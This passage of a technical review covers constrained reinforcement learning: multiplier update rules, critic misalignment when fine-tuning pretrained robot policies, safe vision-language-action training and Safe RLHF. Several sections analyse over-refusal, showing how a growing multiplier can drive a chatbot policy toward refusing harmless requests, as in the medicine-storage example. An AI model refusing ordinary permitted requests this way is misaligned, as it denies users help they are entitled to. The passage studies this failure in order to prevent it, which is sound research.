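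Safe RLHF's cost model already scored responses, so this change in target is new only relative to refusal training. Multiplying helpfulness $h$ by safety $s$ does, however, limit how far a scoring error can push the policy. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 0.9, a partial answer 0.6 and a bare refusal 0.1, and all three are safe. If the safety model wrongly gives the full answer 0.5, its reward falls to 0.45 and the partial answer wins. The refusal wins only if the safety model scores both the full and partial answers near zero. The product has no multiplier that can rise until refusing beats everything else, and a response with a safety score of 1 gains nothing from more caution. But the product also sets no limit on harm. A response with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.7$ earns more than a fully safe one with $h = 0.6$.

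Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model that differed only in its safety training. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, human reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent. In a separate, automatically graded test on about 9,000 safety-related prompts, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe on the rest.

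Most of the gain in helpfulness came on malicious prompts, where it exceeded one point on a four-point scale. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one, so much of the gain reflects better refusals. On benign prompts, where a loss of competence would show, the improvement was small but statistically significant. The comparison therefore supports scoring outputs to reduce over-refusal, though the effect on harmless requests is much smaller than the headline figures.

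The decision still depends partly on the request. Under OpenAI's policy, the model refuses a user who states a clear intent to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps more of the older approach. It preserves the boundary between answering and refusing, and steers the model's internal activations so that the model explains its refusals and offers alternatives.

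## Starting the run from a pretrained policy

A constrained run can damage a pretrained policy in the first few hundred updates, even with a reachable limit and an accurate cost signal. The critics and the multiplier determine each update, but they may not suit the pretrained policy. If the critics, which predict future reward and cost, rank actions wrongly, each update moves a competent policy toward worse behavior.

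### Direct fine-tuning on simulated robots

Chen and colleagues studied this problem in ten simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each and a cost limit of 20 per episode. They first trained a policy offline, from a fixed set of recorded runs, with the CPQ algorithm. They then continued training online, where the policy acts in the simulator, with SAC-lag, a standard constrained algorithm. The robot ran three episodes for each update.

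The table gives reward and cost for six of the tasks after 500 updates (4,000 for AntCircle and HalfCheetah). Marvel, the researchers' own method, corrects the critics before fine-tuning and adjusts the multiplier faster during it.

| Task | Pretrained policy | Direct fine-tuning | Training from scratch | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166.0 / 11.0 | 176.6 / 18.5 | 241.7 / 10.9 | 603.9 / 19.8 |
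| BallRun | 262.0 / 3.0 | 132.2 / 23.0 | 315.2 / 5.6 | 306.6 / 5.5 |
| CarCircle | 265.0 / 14.0 | 141.6 / 24.1 | 115.2 / 12.7 | 341.3 / 19.5 |
| CarRun | 544.0 / 72.0 | 391.4 / 16.9 | 293.5 / 7.2 | 547.5 / 18.2 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 0.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 113.0 / 17.0 | 974.1 / 15.4 | 1074.3 / 28.8 | 1544.8 / 20.0 |

The BallCircle controller lost two thirds of its reward in the first 100 updates and had only just recovered by the end. In four of the other five tasks, direct fine-tuning finished with less reward than the pretrained policy. Marvel brought the cost down in CarRun without losing any reward, even though the pretrained policy was far over the limit.

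The contrast is weaker in other tasks. In BallRun, training from scratch did slightly better than Marvel. In HalfCheetah, direct fine-tuning raised the reward almost ninefold and met the limit, although it started from a poor pretrained policy. Marvel barely improved the policy in a seventh task, AntRun. Its AntCircle result is also less impressive than it looks, because a larger pretrained model earned 221.6 on the same task, at a cost of 54.7. A reward of 5.6 means the robot stays safe but achieves almost nothing.

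Direct fine-tuning can also make a policy both less useful and less safe, rather than too cautious. After 100 updates in CarCircle, the reward had fallen from 265.0 to 73.2 and the cost had risen from 14.0 to 71.1.

### Why the pretrained critics mislead the policy

Leaving out a small bonus for randomness, SAC-lag shifts the policy toward actions with a high value of

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_c(s,a)$$

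Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward that the reward critic predicts after action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q_c(s,a)$ is the predicted future cost. The expression contains no KL penalty or other reference to the pretrained policy, so good pretrained behavior survives only if the critics predict a favorable balance of reward and cost for it.

Offline algorithms distort these ratings on purpose. Without a chance to try an action, an algorithm can't discover that it has overrated it, so it treats unfamiliar actions as bad. CPQ raises the predicted cost of actions that are missing from the data. It then trains the reward critic toward

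$$r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s',a') < l\}\; Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is again the discount, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the predicted cost is below a threshold $l$ and 0 otherwise. Future reward therefore counts only when the cost critic considers the next action safe. If a fast lap includes one unfamiliar turn, the critic may credit only the reward before that turn. This keeps an offline policy close to its data, but the critic no longer predicts what the policy will actually earn.

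Sparse costs add to the distortion. Most recorded actions have zero cost, so the cost critic predicts almost no cost for familiar actions, while CPQ raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar ones. Any positive multiplier then pushes the policy to stay with familiar actions, even if it is well below the limit. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why the BallCircle run stayed near zero cost for so long when the limit was 20.

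They also measured how well the critics ranked different starting points, each consisting of a state and an action. They ran ten simulations from each starting point and compared the average result with the critic's prediction. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orderings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. "After" means after Marvel's correction.

| Task and critic | Starting points | Before | After |
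|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle, reward | From the data | −0.39 | 0.83 |
| BallCircle, reward | Random | −0.24 | 0.57 |
| BallCircle, cost | From the data | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| BallCircle, cost | Random | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| CarRun, reward | From the data | −0.51 | 0.83 |
| CarRun, reward | Random | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| CarRun, cost | From the data | −0.43 | 0.49 |
| CarRun, cost | Random | −0.24 | 0.13 |

The negative correlations help explain why reward in BallCircle fell from about 166, which pessimism about cost doesn't. A policy that merely didn't explore would have stayed near that reward, but a reward critic that ranks actions in roughly the wrong order would lower it. The measurement is indirect, however, because it compares actions taken in different states, whereas a policy update compares actions available in the same state. A critic could score promising states highly and still misrank the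 actions within them.

### Value pre-alignment

Marvel's correction, value pre-alignment, happens before any online training. It freezes the pretrained policy $\pi_0$ and goes through the recorded data again, this time fitting the critics to what $\pi_0$ itself would earn, without the pessimistic terms. The target for the reward critic is

$$r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_0}\left[Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi_0(a' \mid s')\right]$$

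The cost critic's target has the same form, with $c$ in place of $r$ and its own, smaller $\alpha$. The logarithm adds value where the policy spreads its probability over many actions, which encourages exploration where pretraining did not make the policy strongly favor any one action. The procedure needs no new interaction with the environment.

Chen and colleagues prove that each pass multiplies the bound on the critic's initial error by $\gamma$. At their value of 0.99, 500 passes reduce that part of the error to less than 1 percent. The remaining error depends on the amount of data and how well it covers the policy's behavior, so the method can do little about actions missing from the recordings. CarRun's reward critic still ranked random starting points no better than chance. The corrected critics also tend to overrate unfamiliar actions. The researchers welcome this because it encourages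 exploration, but it can cause a burst of violations early in fine-tuning, which is a bigger problem for a real robot than for a simulated one.

An ablation in BallCircle shows which parts of the correction matter:

| Critics corrected | Final reward | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both, with the exploration term | 603.9 | 19.8 |
| Both, without the exploration term | 511.3 | 16.9 |
| Reward critic only | 364.7 | 11.2 |
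| Cost critic only | 64.1 | 5.3 |
| Both replaced by new critics trained on the same data | 1.2 | 51.0 |

Correcting only the cost critic left the policy far below its pretrained reward of 166.0, so most of the damage in this task came through the reward critic. The cost critic still matters, because in other tasks correcting only the reward critic made training unstable, and in CarRun the cost rose sharply past the limit. In the last row, new critics trained for the same short period ruined the policy, which shows that the pretrained critics contained useful information despite their poor rankings.

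Every run in this ablation used Marvel's faster multiplier control, so that control alone can't make up for bad critics. Results from other methods support this. The researchers gave the same control to SO2, JSRL and PEX, three existing ways of moving from offline to online training, and none earned more than 58.4 in BallCircle. The paper is inconsistent about whether the direct fine-tuning runs also used this control, but a separate run with the faster control and uncorrected critics learned roughly as poorly as direct fine-tuning.

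### The multiplier doesn't transfer

A multiplier learned by an offline algorithm can be far too large to reuse online. In BallCircle, the offline algorithm BEAR-lag learned a multiplier of about 1,500, while online fine-tuning with SAC-lag needed about 0.65. At $\lambda = 1{,}500$, avoiding one unit of cost is worth more than twice the reward that the best policy earns in a whole episode, so a run that started with this multiplier would push the policy to give up the task to avoid even a small cost.

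The gap makes sense because a multiplier balances a specific reward critic against a specific cost critic, alongside any other penalties the algorithm imposes. Online training changes all of these, so the multiplier's old value no longer applies.

Starting the multiplier at zero causes the opposite problem, particularly after value pre-alignment, because the critics then encourage exploration while the objective puts no weight on cost. When Chen and colleagues used ordinary multiplier updates with corrected critics in BallCircle, starting at zero led to large violations and slow learning, while starting at 0.65 kept the cost under control. They found 0.65 by trial, and no theory predicts it. Marvel avoids this guesswork with a control rule that reacts quickly to the current violation.

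A good starting multiplier without corrected critics also helped, but not enough. The two repairs solve different problems, and the combination did best.

How a run fails also depends on the pretraining algorithm. Chen and colleagues repeated the BallCircle experiment with a policy pretrained with BEAR-lag, which had a reward of 394.0 and a cost of 19.0. Direct fine-tuning raised its reward to 440.2 but also raised its cost to 100.0, five times the limit. The policy pretrained with CPQ had first become too cautious in the same task and under the same online algorithm. Marvel worked with both policies, and it brought the BEAR-lag policy to a reward of 552.3 and a cost of 15.2.

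These experiments give more evidence about learning quickly under a limit than about preserving what a policy knows. Two BallCircle policies that started at rewards of 166.0 and 446.0 both ended at a little over 600 under Marvel, so the better start made almost no difference to the final reward. Because each policy had only one task, the experiments couldn't have detected the loss of any other skill.

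### The same drop without a safety constraint

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar collapse in runs without a cost limit. On a simulated kitchen task, policies pretrained with two standard offline algorithms fell to nearly 0 percent success as soon as online training began, and they never recovered. A third algorithm, designed for this transition, recovered but barely improved on its pretrained performance. Part of the damage in constrained runs therefore probably comes from moving from recorded data to live training, and the cost critic and the multiplier then make it worse.

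Zhou and colleagues call a drop that may be temporary "unlearning" and reserve "forgetting" for damage from which the policy can hardly recover. By these definitions, the drop in the BallCircle run was unlearning, because the policy's reward was back above its pretrained level after 500 updates.

One explanation for the collapse is a "downward spiral" in the critic. The first live episodes contain states and actions missing from the recorded data, and a pessimistic critic gives these low values. Training uses those values as targets for the actions that lead there, so the underestimate spreads backward to actions that were fine. If the online algorithm is also pessimistic, it lowers the values further. By the time the critic's estimates recover, the policy has already changed to fit the wrong values.

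Their remedy, Warm-Start RL, first runs the frozen pretrained policy for 5,000 steps to collect data. It then trains on that data and new experience using an ordinary online algorithm without pessimistic terms. Performance still dipped at first but recovered quickly, and the method matched or beat the alternatives on seven tasks. Without the warmup, it learned more slowly or less reliably.

Value pre-alignment corrects the critics with old data, while Warm-Start RL uses new data, which is more informative because it shows what the policy does now. However, collecting new data incurs the pretrained policy's costs. In BallCircle or CarRun, 5,000 steps would be 25 episodes. Over those episodes, the BallCircle policy would average a cost of 11, well within the limit, while the CarRun policy would average 72. Warm-Start RL is therefore reasonable for a pretrained policy that is already safe, but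 risky for one that needs fine-tuning because it is unsafe. The Warm-Start RL study also had no cost critic, so it did not test whether a warmup would correct one.

Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *FOSP*, protect the pretrained policy by not updating it at all. They freeze it and train a second policy beside it. In each state both policies propose an action, and the system picks proposal $k$ with probability

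$$P(k) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a_k)/\alpha\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(Q(s,a_j)/\alpha\right)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the choice favors the higher value. The old skills stay available however badly the new policy begins. But the critic makes the choice, and a critic that ranks actions backward will tend to pick the worse proposal. FOSP builds on PEX, one of the methods that failed in Chen and colleagues' BallCircle test, where it finished with a reward of −4.3. In AntCircle, on the other hand, PEX earned slightly more than Marvel.

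FOSP differs from that version of PEX in ways that may help. Its offline critic learns values mainly from recorded actions, so it has less need to penalize unfamiliar ones. It also estimates the probability $u(s)$ that the policy will violate a constraint from state $s$, and uses it to weigh the two goals:

$$V_r(s)\,(1 - u(s)) - V_c(s)\,u(s)$$

Here $V_r$ and $V_c$ are the predicted future reward and cost. Where a violation is unlikely, the policy optimizes almost entirely for reward. Cao and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks with camera images as the only input, and on a real robot arm. They report costs close to zero in simulation.

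### SafeVLA and SafeDojo

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Fine-tuning can destroy many more abilities in a VLA than in a BallCircle controller, because the VLA builds on broad training in images and language.

SafeVLA, a 2025 method whose developers include Josef Dai of the Safe RLHF team, brought constrained fine-tuning to these models. It starts from SPOC, a policy for household robots in simulated homes, and trains it with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier. The costs cover hazards such as fragile objects, blind corners and dangerous equipment. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that the method provokes unsafe behavior so that the policy can learn from violations.

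*SafeDojo* (2026) reports the most useful test of whether such training preserves task ability, because it counts task success separately from safe success, which also requires that the robot never touches an obstacle. All methods started from the same OpenVLA-OFT model, already fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations. The table gives both success rates in percent for four groups of manipulation tasks.

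| Task group | Starting model | PPO without a safety constraint | SafeVLA | SafeDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 29.5 / 22.5 | 35.0 / 28.0 | 41.0 / 34.5 | 59.5 / 51.5 |
| Goal | 83.5 / 73.5 | 84.0 / 73.0 | 83.5 / 79.5 | 80.0 / 78.5 |
| Object | 50.5 / 26.0 | 48.5 / 27.0 | 54.5 / 35.0 | 73.5 / 49.0 |
| Long | 45.0 / 34.0 | 49.0 / 31.5 | 38.0 / 31.0 | 45.0 / 34.0 |
| Average | 52.1 / 39.0 | 54.1 / 39.9 | 54.3 / 45.0 | 64.5 / 53.3 |

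On average, SafeVLA improved safety without reducing task success. The exception was the Long group, where the robot has to place two objects in sequence and task success fell by 7 points. Nearly all of that loss came from one task, putting two mugs on two plates, where success dropped from 62 to 36 percent. That task was already fairly safe, and the share of attempts without a collision rose only from 90 to 94 percent.

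SafeDojo raised average task success by 12 points, and the gains came in the two groups where the starting model was weak at completing tasks safely. Task success fell by 3.5 points in the Goal group, where the starting model already succeeded 83.5 percent of the time. Much of the average gain came from something other than the safety constraint, since WMPO, which trains in the same general way without one, reached 60.6 percent task success and 44.9 percent safe success.

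SafeDojo trains inside a world model, a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after a series of movements, so collisions during training don't break anything. For each starting scene, the policy generates 16 attempts. One classifier scores the predicted frames for success, and another network estimates the probability of contact at each step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, with a limit of 0.2. Each attempt is compared with the others in its group, and training favors those with a high relative reward minus $\lambda$ times their relative cost. The method has no critic, which avoids the problem of inheriting a bad one. It also has no KL penalty and relies on clipping to keep each update small.

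The starting multiplier still mattered a great deal. On one Spatial task, where the starting model succeeded 20 percent of the time, *SafeDojo* gives these results:

| Starting $\lambda$ | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

A bad starting value of the multiplier $\lambda$ persists because each update changes it by only 0.05 times the difference between the average cost and the limit, so $\lambda$ can fall by at most 0.01 at a time. Moving from 0.6 to 0.2 would take 40 updates at zero cost, or about 80 at the cost of 0.101 that the chosen model reached. The runs had only 20 to 100 updates. A developer who fine-tunes briefly to protect a pretrained model therefore can't count on the updates to correct a bad starting value in time.

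Safety and success also support each other more in these tasks than they do for a chatbot. A collision can knock over the target or loosen the robot's grip, so avoiding contact helps the robot finish. But training still needs the task reward. When the researchers removed it and kept the cost, success on the same Spatial task fell to 3 percent.

The results were similar on a real robot arm. Over five tasks with ten attempts each, the starting model succeeded 20 percent of the time, SafeVLA 40 percent and SafeDojo 76 percent. Their safe success rates were 10, 36 and 70 percent, respectively. Fifty attempts per method is a small sample, though the differences are large.

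### ShieldVLA and recovery near danger

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, remove the tradeoff between reward and cost from most of the training. Their safety critic estimates the worst moment ahead instead of adding up future costs. Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative in violations. The value of a state is

$$V_s(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t)$$

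The value is negative if every way of continuing leads to a violation. A robot half a meter from a wall may have a positive margin but a negative value if it is moving too fast to stop.

The corresponding critic $Q_s(o,a)$ judges an action $a$ from the camera image $o$, and a threshold $\delta$ decides what the policy learns from that step:

$$\text{maximize} \quad \begin{cases} \text{task reward} & \text{if } Q_s(o,a) > \delta \\ \lambda\, Q_s(o,a) & \text{if } Q_s(o,a) \le \delta \end{cases}$$

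The robot learns only to do the task where it can stay safe, and only to recover when it is near danger. The weight $\lambda$ still rises while the average cost is over its budget, but it has no direct effect on steps that the critic classifies as safe. RePO protects harmless chatbot answers similarly, but it evaluates finished responses, while ShieldVLA's critic can act before anything has gone wrong. ShieldVLA also trains this critic on the robot's current behavior throughout the run, which avoids the mismatch that Marvel has to repair.

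The margin comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model. In the navigation tasks, it rates each frame on criteria such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading toward it. One safe or unsafe label per episode then calibrates the ratings.

Tayal and Nambi compared the method with SafeVLA and with unconstrained fine-tuning. Success here means reaching the goal without any violation, and cost is the average per episode.

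| Task | Pretrained model | Unconstrained | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot navigation | OmniVLA | 30% / 22.2 | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.9 |
| Household navigation | SPOC | 45% / 13.2 | 59% / 1.8 | 68% / 1.4 |
| Household fetching | SPOC | 15% / 14.1 | 34% / 9.0 | 49% / 5.5 |
| Robot arm reaching | OpenVLA-OFT | 10% / 45.0 | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.5 |

ShieldVLA did better than SafeVLA on both measures in all four tasks, and its average cost across them was about 55 percent lower. The paper's headline reduction of 57 percent includes a fifth, simpler task, for which its figures are inconsistent. Both constrained methods beat unconstrained fine-tuning on success, but this is weak evidence that they preserved task ability, because a robot that reached every target but brushed an obstacle each time would score zero.

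An ablation on the TurtleBot task kept the safety critic but replaced the gate with a Lagrangian penalty. Success fell from 54 to 33 percent and the cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8. Both versions confined safety training to risky states, because the penalty was zero whenever the critic's value was positive. The main difference was that the gated version ignored the task reward near danger, so at least in this task, the benefit seems to come from letting the robot concentrate on recovery. Tayal and Nambi instead credit the gate for confining safety training to risky states, but the experiment didn't test that explanation against a penalty that also applies to safe steps.

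The gate can still make a robot too cautious if its cost signal is crude. When the researchers replaced the graded margin with a simple collision signal, costs fell, but success also fell from 54 to 31 percent in TurtleBot navigation and from 45 to 25 percent in arm reaching. They explain that a collision signal doesn't show how close the danger is, so the gate closes too early and keeps the robot out of states where it could work safely. Household navigation hardly changed. In household fetching, success rose from 49 to 60 percent, but costs rose too.

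## Updating the multiplier

Even with a reachable limit and sound critics, a run can damage the policy if $\lambda$ moves too far or too late. The standard rule changes it after every batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\right)$$

Here $\hat{J}_C$ is the batch's average cost and $\alpha$ is a step size. The excess, $\hat{J}_C - d$, is positive while the policy violates the limit.

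### A running sum of past violations

As long as $\lambda$ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus $\alpha$ times the sum of every excess so far, so it reflects the history of the run as well as the policy's present behavior. If the excess starts at 2 and falls steadily to 0 over 100 updates, with $\alpha = 0.05$, $\lambda$ rises by about 5 and peaks just as the cost reaches the limit. It can fall only while the cost is below the limit, and the total shortfall must match the total excess to undo the whole increase. If the peak penalty is larger than the policy needed, the policy becomes overcautious while $\lambda$ comes down. Then $\lambda$ falls too far, violations return and the cycle repeats.

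The sum also turns small, persistent errors into large penalties. A slightly biased cost model could produce a false excess of 0.2. If the policy can't remove that excess, it adds 5 to $\lambda$ in 500 updates at the same $\alpha$. In the example about storing medicines safely, increasing $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 raises refusals from 2 percent to 94.5 percent.

A temporary peak in $\lambda$ can do lasting harm because the policy learns from the responses it samples. If it always matched the closed-form solution, which depends only on the current $\lambda$, it would recover as $\lambda$ fell. At $\lambda = 10$, the two useful answers in the example have a combined probability of 0.016 percent, so only about one in 48 batches of 128 responses to that prompt would contain either of them. In the other batches, every response is a refusal, so no comparison favors answering, even after $\lambda$ has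 come down. The KL penalty doesn't help if training computes it from sampled responses, because it lowers the score of every refusal equally. At $\lambda = 5$, a batch would still contain about seven useful answers, which makes recovery much easier.

The loss isn't always permanent. The BallCircle controller regained its pretrained reward within 500 updates, perhaps because SAC-lag's bonus for randomness kept it trying alternatives.

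### Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule

Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of the multiplier instead:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\hat{J}_C - d)$$

This keeps $\lambda$ positive. The extra factor of $\lambda$ appears because they take the gradient with respect to $\ln\lambda$, and it makes a multiplier that is already high rise much faster. Their runs started at a $\lambda$ of 1, 0.5 and 1 in the three rounds, with $\alpha$ at 0.01 in the first and 0.04 in the others. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and the cost held 2 above the limit, the two rules behave as follows:

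| Updates | Standard rule | Safe RLHF's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| 13 | 2.0 | 16.5 |
| 15 | 2.2 | over 8,000 |

A real run would rarely get this far, since the cost normally falls as $\lambda$ rises. The danger is that the cost stays above the limit even as $\lambda$ rises, as when the limit is infeasible. Neither the published rule nor its published settings include an upper bound on $\lambda$. The rule also uses a moving average of the cost, which reduces noise but makes $\lambda$ respond later to changes in the cost.

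The rule lowers $\lambda$ more slowly as $\lambda$ shrinks. If the cost stays 2 below the limit, $\lambda$ takes about 110 updates to fall from 1 to 0.1, and it never reaches zero. A policy that became safe long ago is therefore still rewarded slightly for making harmless answers more cautious.

### How normalization limits the damage

Safe RLHF's division of each policy update by $1 + \lambda$ does more than keep the updates stable, because Dai and colleagues include the KL penalty in both the reward and the cost. Write $k$ for $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. The combined score is then

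$$\frac{(r - \beta k) - \lambda\,(c + \beta k)}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r - \lambda c}{1+\lambda} - \beta k$$

The KL penalty keeps its full weight $\beta$ while the rest of the score shrinks, so the best policy at a fixed $\lambda$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{(1+\lambda)\,\beta}\right)$$

Relative to the plain formula, the effective KL weight grows from $\beta$ to $(1+\lambda)\beta$. In the medicine example, this changes the refusal rate considerably:

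| $\beta$ | $\lambda$ | Refusals, plain formula | Refusals, normalized formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 5 | 94.5% | 12.6% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 89% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 100% | 99.8% |

As $\lambda$ grows without bound, the exponent approaches $-c/\beta$ instead of diverging. At $\beta = 1$, refusals therefore never exceed 17.3 percent. The expected cost also never falls below 0.126, so the policy cannot meet a cost limit of 0, even though a policy that always refuses would. Under that limit, the multiplier keeps growing while the policy hardly changes.

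The protection depends on $\beta$ being large relative to the differences in cost. At Safe RLHF's value of 0.1, the normalized policy can still collapse into refusal, as the last row of the table shows. Normalization probably reduced the damage early in those runs, but it couldn't have made an arbitrarily high multiplier safe.

### Reacting to the current violation

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies the standard update as an integral controller, a familiar engineering device that acts only on the accumulated error. A badly tuned integral controller oscillates. In the paper's experiments, the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of this oscillation.

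Their remedy adds two terms, giving a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. With $e_t$ for the excess at update $t$ and $I_t$ for its running sum, which can't fall below zero, the rule is

$$\lambda_t = \max\left(0,\; K_P\, e_t + K_I\, I_t + K_D \max(0,\, \hat{J}_{C,t} - \hat{J}_{C,t-1})\right)$$

The proportional term responds to the current violation and falls to zero when the cost reaches the limit. In the earlier example, where the excess fell from 2 to 0, setting $K_P = 1$ would immediately add 2 to $\lambda$, and this addition would shrink to 0 along with the excess, so less of the penalty would have to come from the running sum. The derivative term adds a penalty while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit.

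Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals among hazards. In the hardest tasks, a four-legged robot with 12 joints also had to learn to walk. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept the reward high over a wide range of $K_I$. In all four tasks where they varied $K_I$, the proportional term also reduced the total violation during training, except at very high $K_I$, where the integral term dominated. In one task, the derivative term eliminated the remaining overshoot.

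Raising $K_I$ alone also stopped the oscillation in cost, but it lowered the final reward. With $K_I = 0.1$, the multiplier swung so widely that the policy alternated between pursuing reward almost exclusively and almost ignoring it. The cost curve still looked good, so a developer who watched only the constraint would have missed the problem. With a moderate $K_I$ and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed steady enough for the policy to learn about reward at every update.

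These robots learned from scratch, so the experiments show how control affects learning but don't measure the loss of pretrained skills. PID control also can't correct a false excess, because its integral term accumulates a constant bias just as the standard rule does. Without that term, some violations would persist.

The right controller settings also depend on the scale of the rewards. If a developer multiplies all rewards by 10, the correct $\lambda$ also grows tenfold, and the old settings become too weak. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Their learning curves were then nearly identical whether they scaled the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

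### Bounded weights that stick

Another approach keeps $\lambda$ from growing without limit. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the reward and the constraints weights that add up to 1. With a single constraint, these weights are

$$\lambda = \frac{e^{z}}{1 + e^{z}}, \qquad \lambda_R = 1 - \lambda$$

where training adjusts $z$. A weight can't exceed 1, but it can stick near either end. The slope of $\lambda$ with respect to $z$ is $\lambda(1 - \lambda)$, which is 0.25 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $\lambda = 0.99$. The same change in $z$ therefore moves the weight 25 times less at the higher value.

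If a long violation has pushed $z$ up to 6, the reward has only 0.25 percent of the weight. Lowering $z$ to 5 raises that share to 0.67 percent, and the reward doesn't regain half the weight until $z$ is back at 0. The policy can therefore spend much of a short run with almost no incentive to be useful. If the updates to $z$ also pass through the slope of the function that converts $z$ to a weight, they shrink when $z$ is far from 0, which delays the recovery further. Girgis and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that enlarges small gradients, which should offset this second delay but not the first.

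A plain cap on $\lambda$ has no such flat region. But the cap must apply to the running sum itself. If it applies only to the value that the policy receives, the sum keeps growing past the cap, and the policy stays under the maximum penalty until the sum falls back below it.

### When normalizing changes the weights

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that replaces the critic with comparisons among several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. With a cost constraint, a developer can combine reward and cost before normalizing, or normalize each separately and then combine them.

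Girgis and colleagues show that the order matters. Let $\sigma_R$, $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_S$ be the standard deviations of the reward, the cost and the combined score $r - \lambda c$, and let $Z_R$ and $Z_C$ be the normalized reward and cost. Combining first gives each response the score

$$\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\, Z_R - \frac{\lambda\,\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}\, Z_C$$

Because $\sigma_S$ depends on $\lambda$, raising the multiplier shrinks every other term. Suppose the reward and cost are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.3. At $\lambda = 1$, the reward's weight is 0.96 and the cost's is 0.29. At $\lambda = 10$, the reward's weight falls to 0.32, while the cost's rises only to 0.95. With several constraints, raising one multiplier weakens enforcement of the others in the same way.

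The distortion is greatest when every response in a group earns the same reward. Then $\sigma_S = \lambda\sigma_C$, and the cost's weight is exactly 1, however small $\lambda$ is. This probably explains the results of an experiment in a simple grid world. The agent earned a reward only for reaching a goal and incurred costs for stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. The limits allowed each violation 1 percent of the time. When Girgis and colleagues combined the scores before normalizing them, both violation rates dropped to nearly zero early in training, although the multipliers were small, and the agent reached the goal less reliably. When they normalized the scores before combining them, the agent used the permitted violations and learned more consistently across five seeds.

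They also fine-tuned a driving model built on Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a general vision-language model. The table gives results on real driving scenes. The overall score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives the wrong way or ignores a traffic light. Otherwise it averages measures such as progress and comfort. The last column is the average deviation from the human driver's path over four seconds.

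| Training | Overall score | Progress | Stays in drivable area | Deviation from human path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.836 | 0.789 | 2.5 |
| Fixed weights based on the model's weaknesses, normalized first | 0.623 | 0.890 | 0.765 | 3.5 |
| Adaptive weights, combined first | 0.743 | 0.868 | 0.887 | 3.3 |
| Adaptive weights, normalized first | 0.774 | 0.796 | 0.928 | 3.4 |
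| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.737 | 0.721 | 0.891 | 4.6 |

The constrained runs improved on the pretrained driver overall, though normalizing first reduced progress by 4 points and PPO reduced it by more than 11. Every method moved the car further from the path a human would take. In synthetic scenes where the car started from a disturbed position, the pretrained model scored 0.444. Normalizing first raised this to 0.516 and PPO raised it to 0.536, but combining first lowered it to 0.436.

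The training curves fit the explanation. With combined scores, the drivable-area constraint had almost all the weight and still missed its target, while progress kept improving. With separate normalization, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. When collisions later became more frequent, their multiplier rose sharply.

Girgis and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems, with short answers as the objective and correctness as one of the constraints. When they combined the scores before normalizing them, the model's answers averaged 120 tokens and were correct 73.1 percent of the time. When they normalized the scores first, answers averaged 257 tokens and were correct 88.7 percent of the time. A constraint can therefore protect a skill as well as prevent harm, but only if the update preserves the weight the multiplier is meant to give it.

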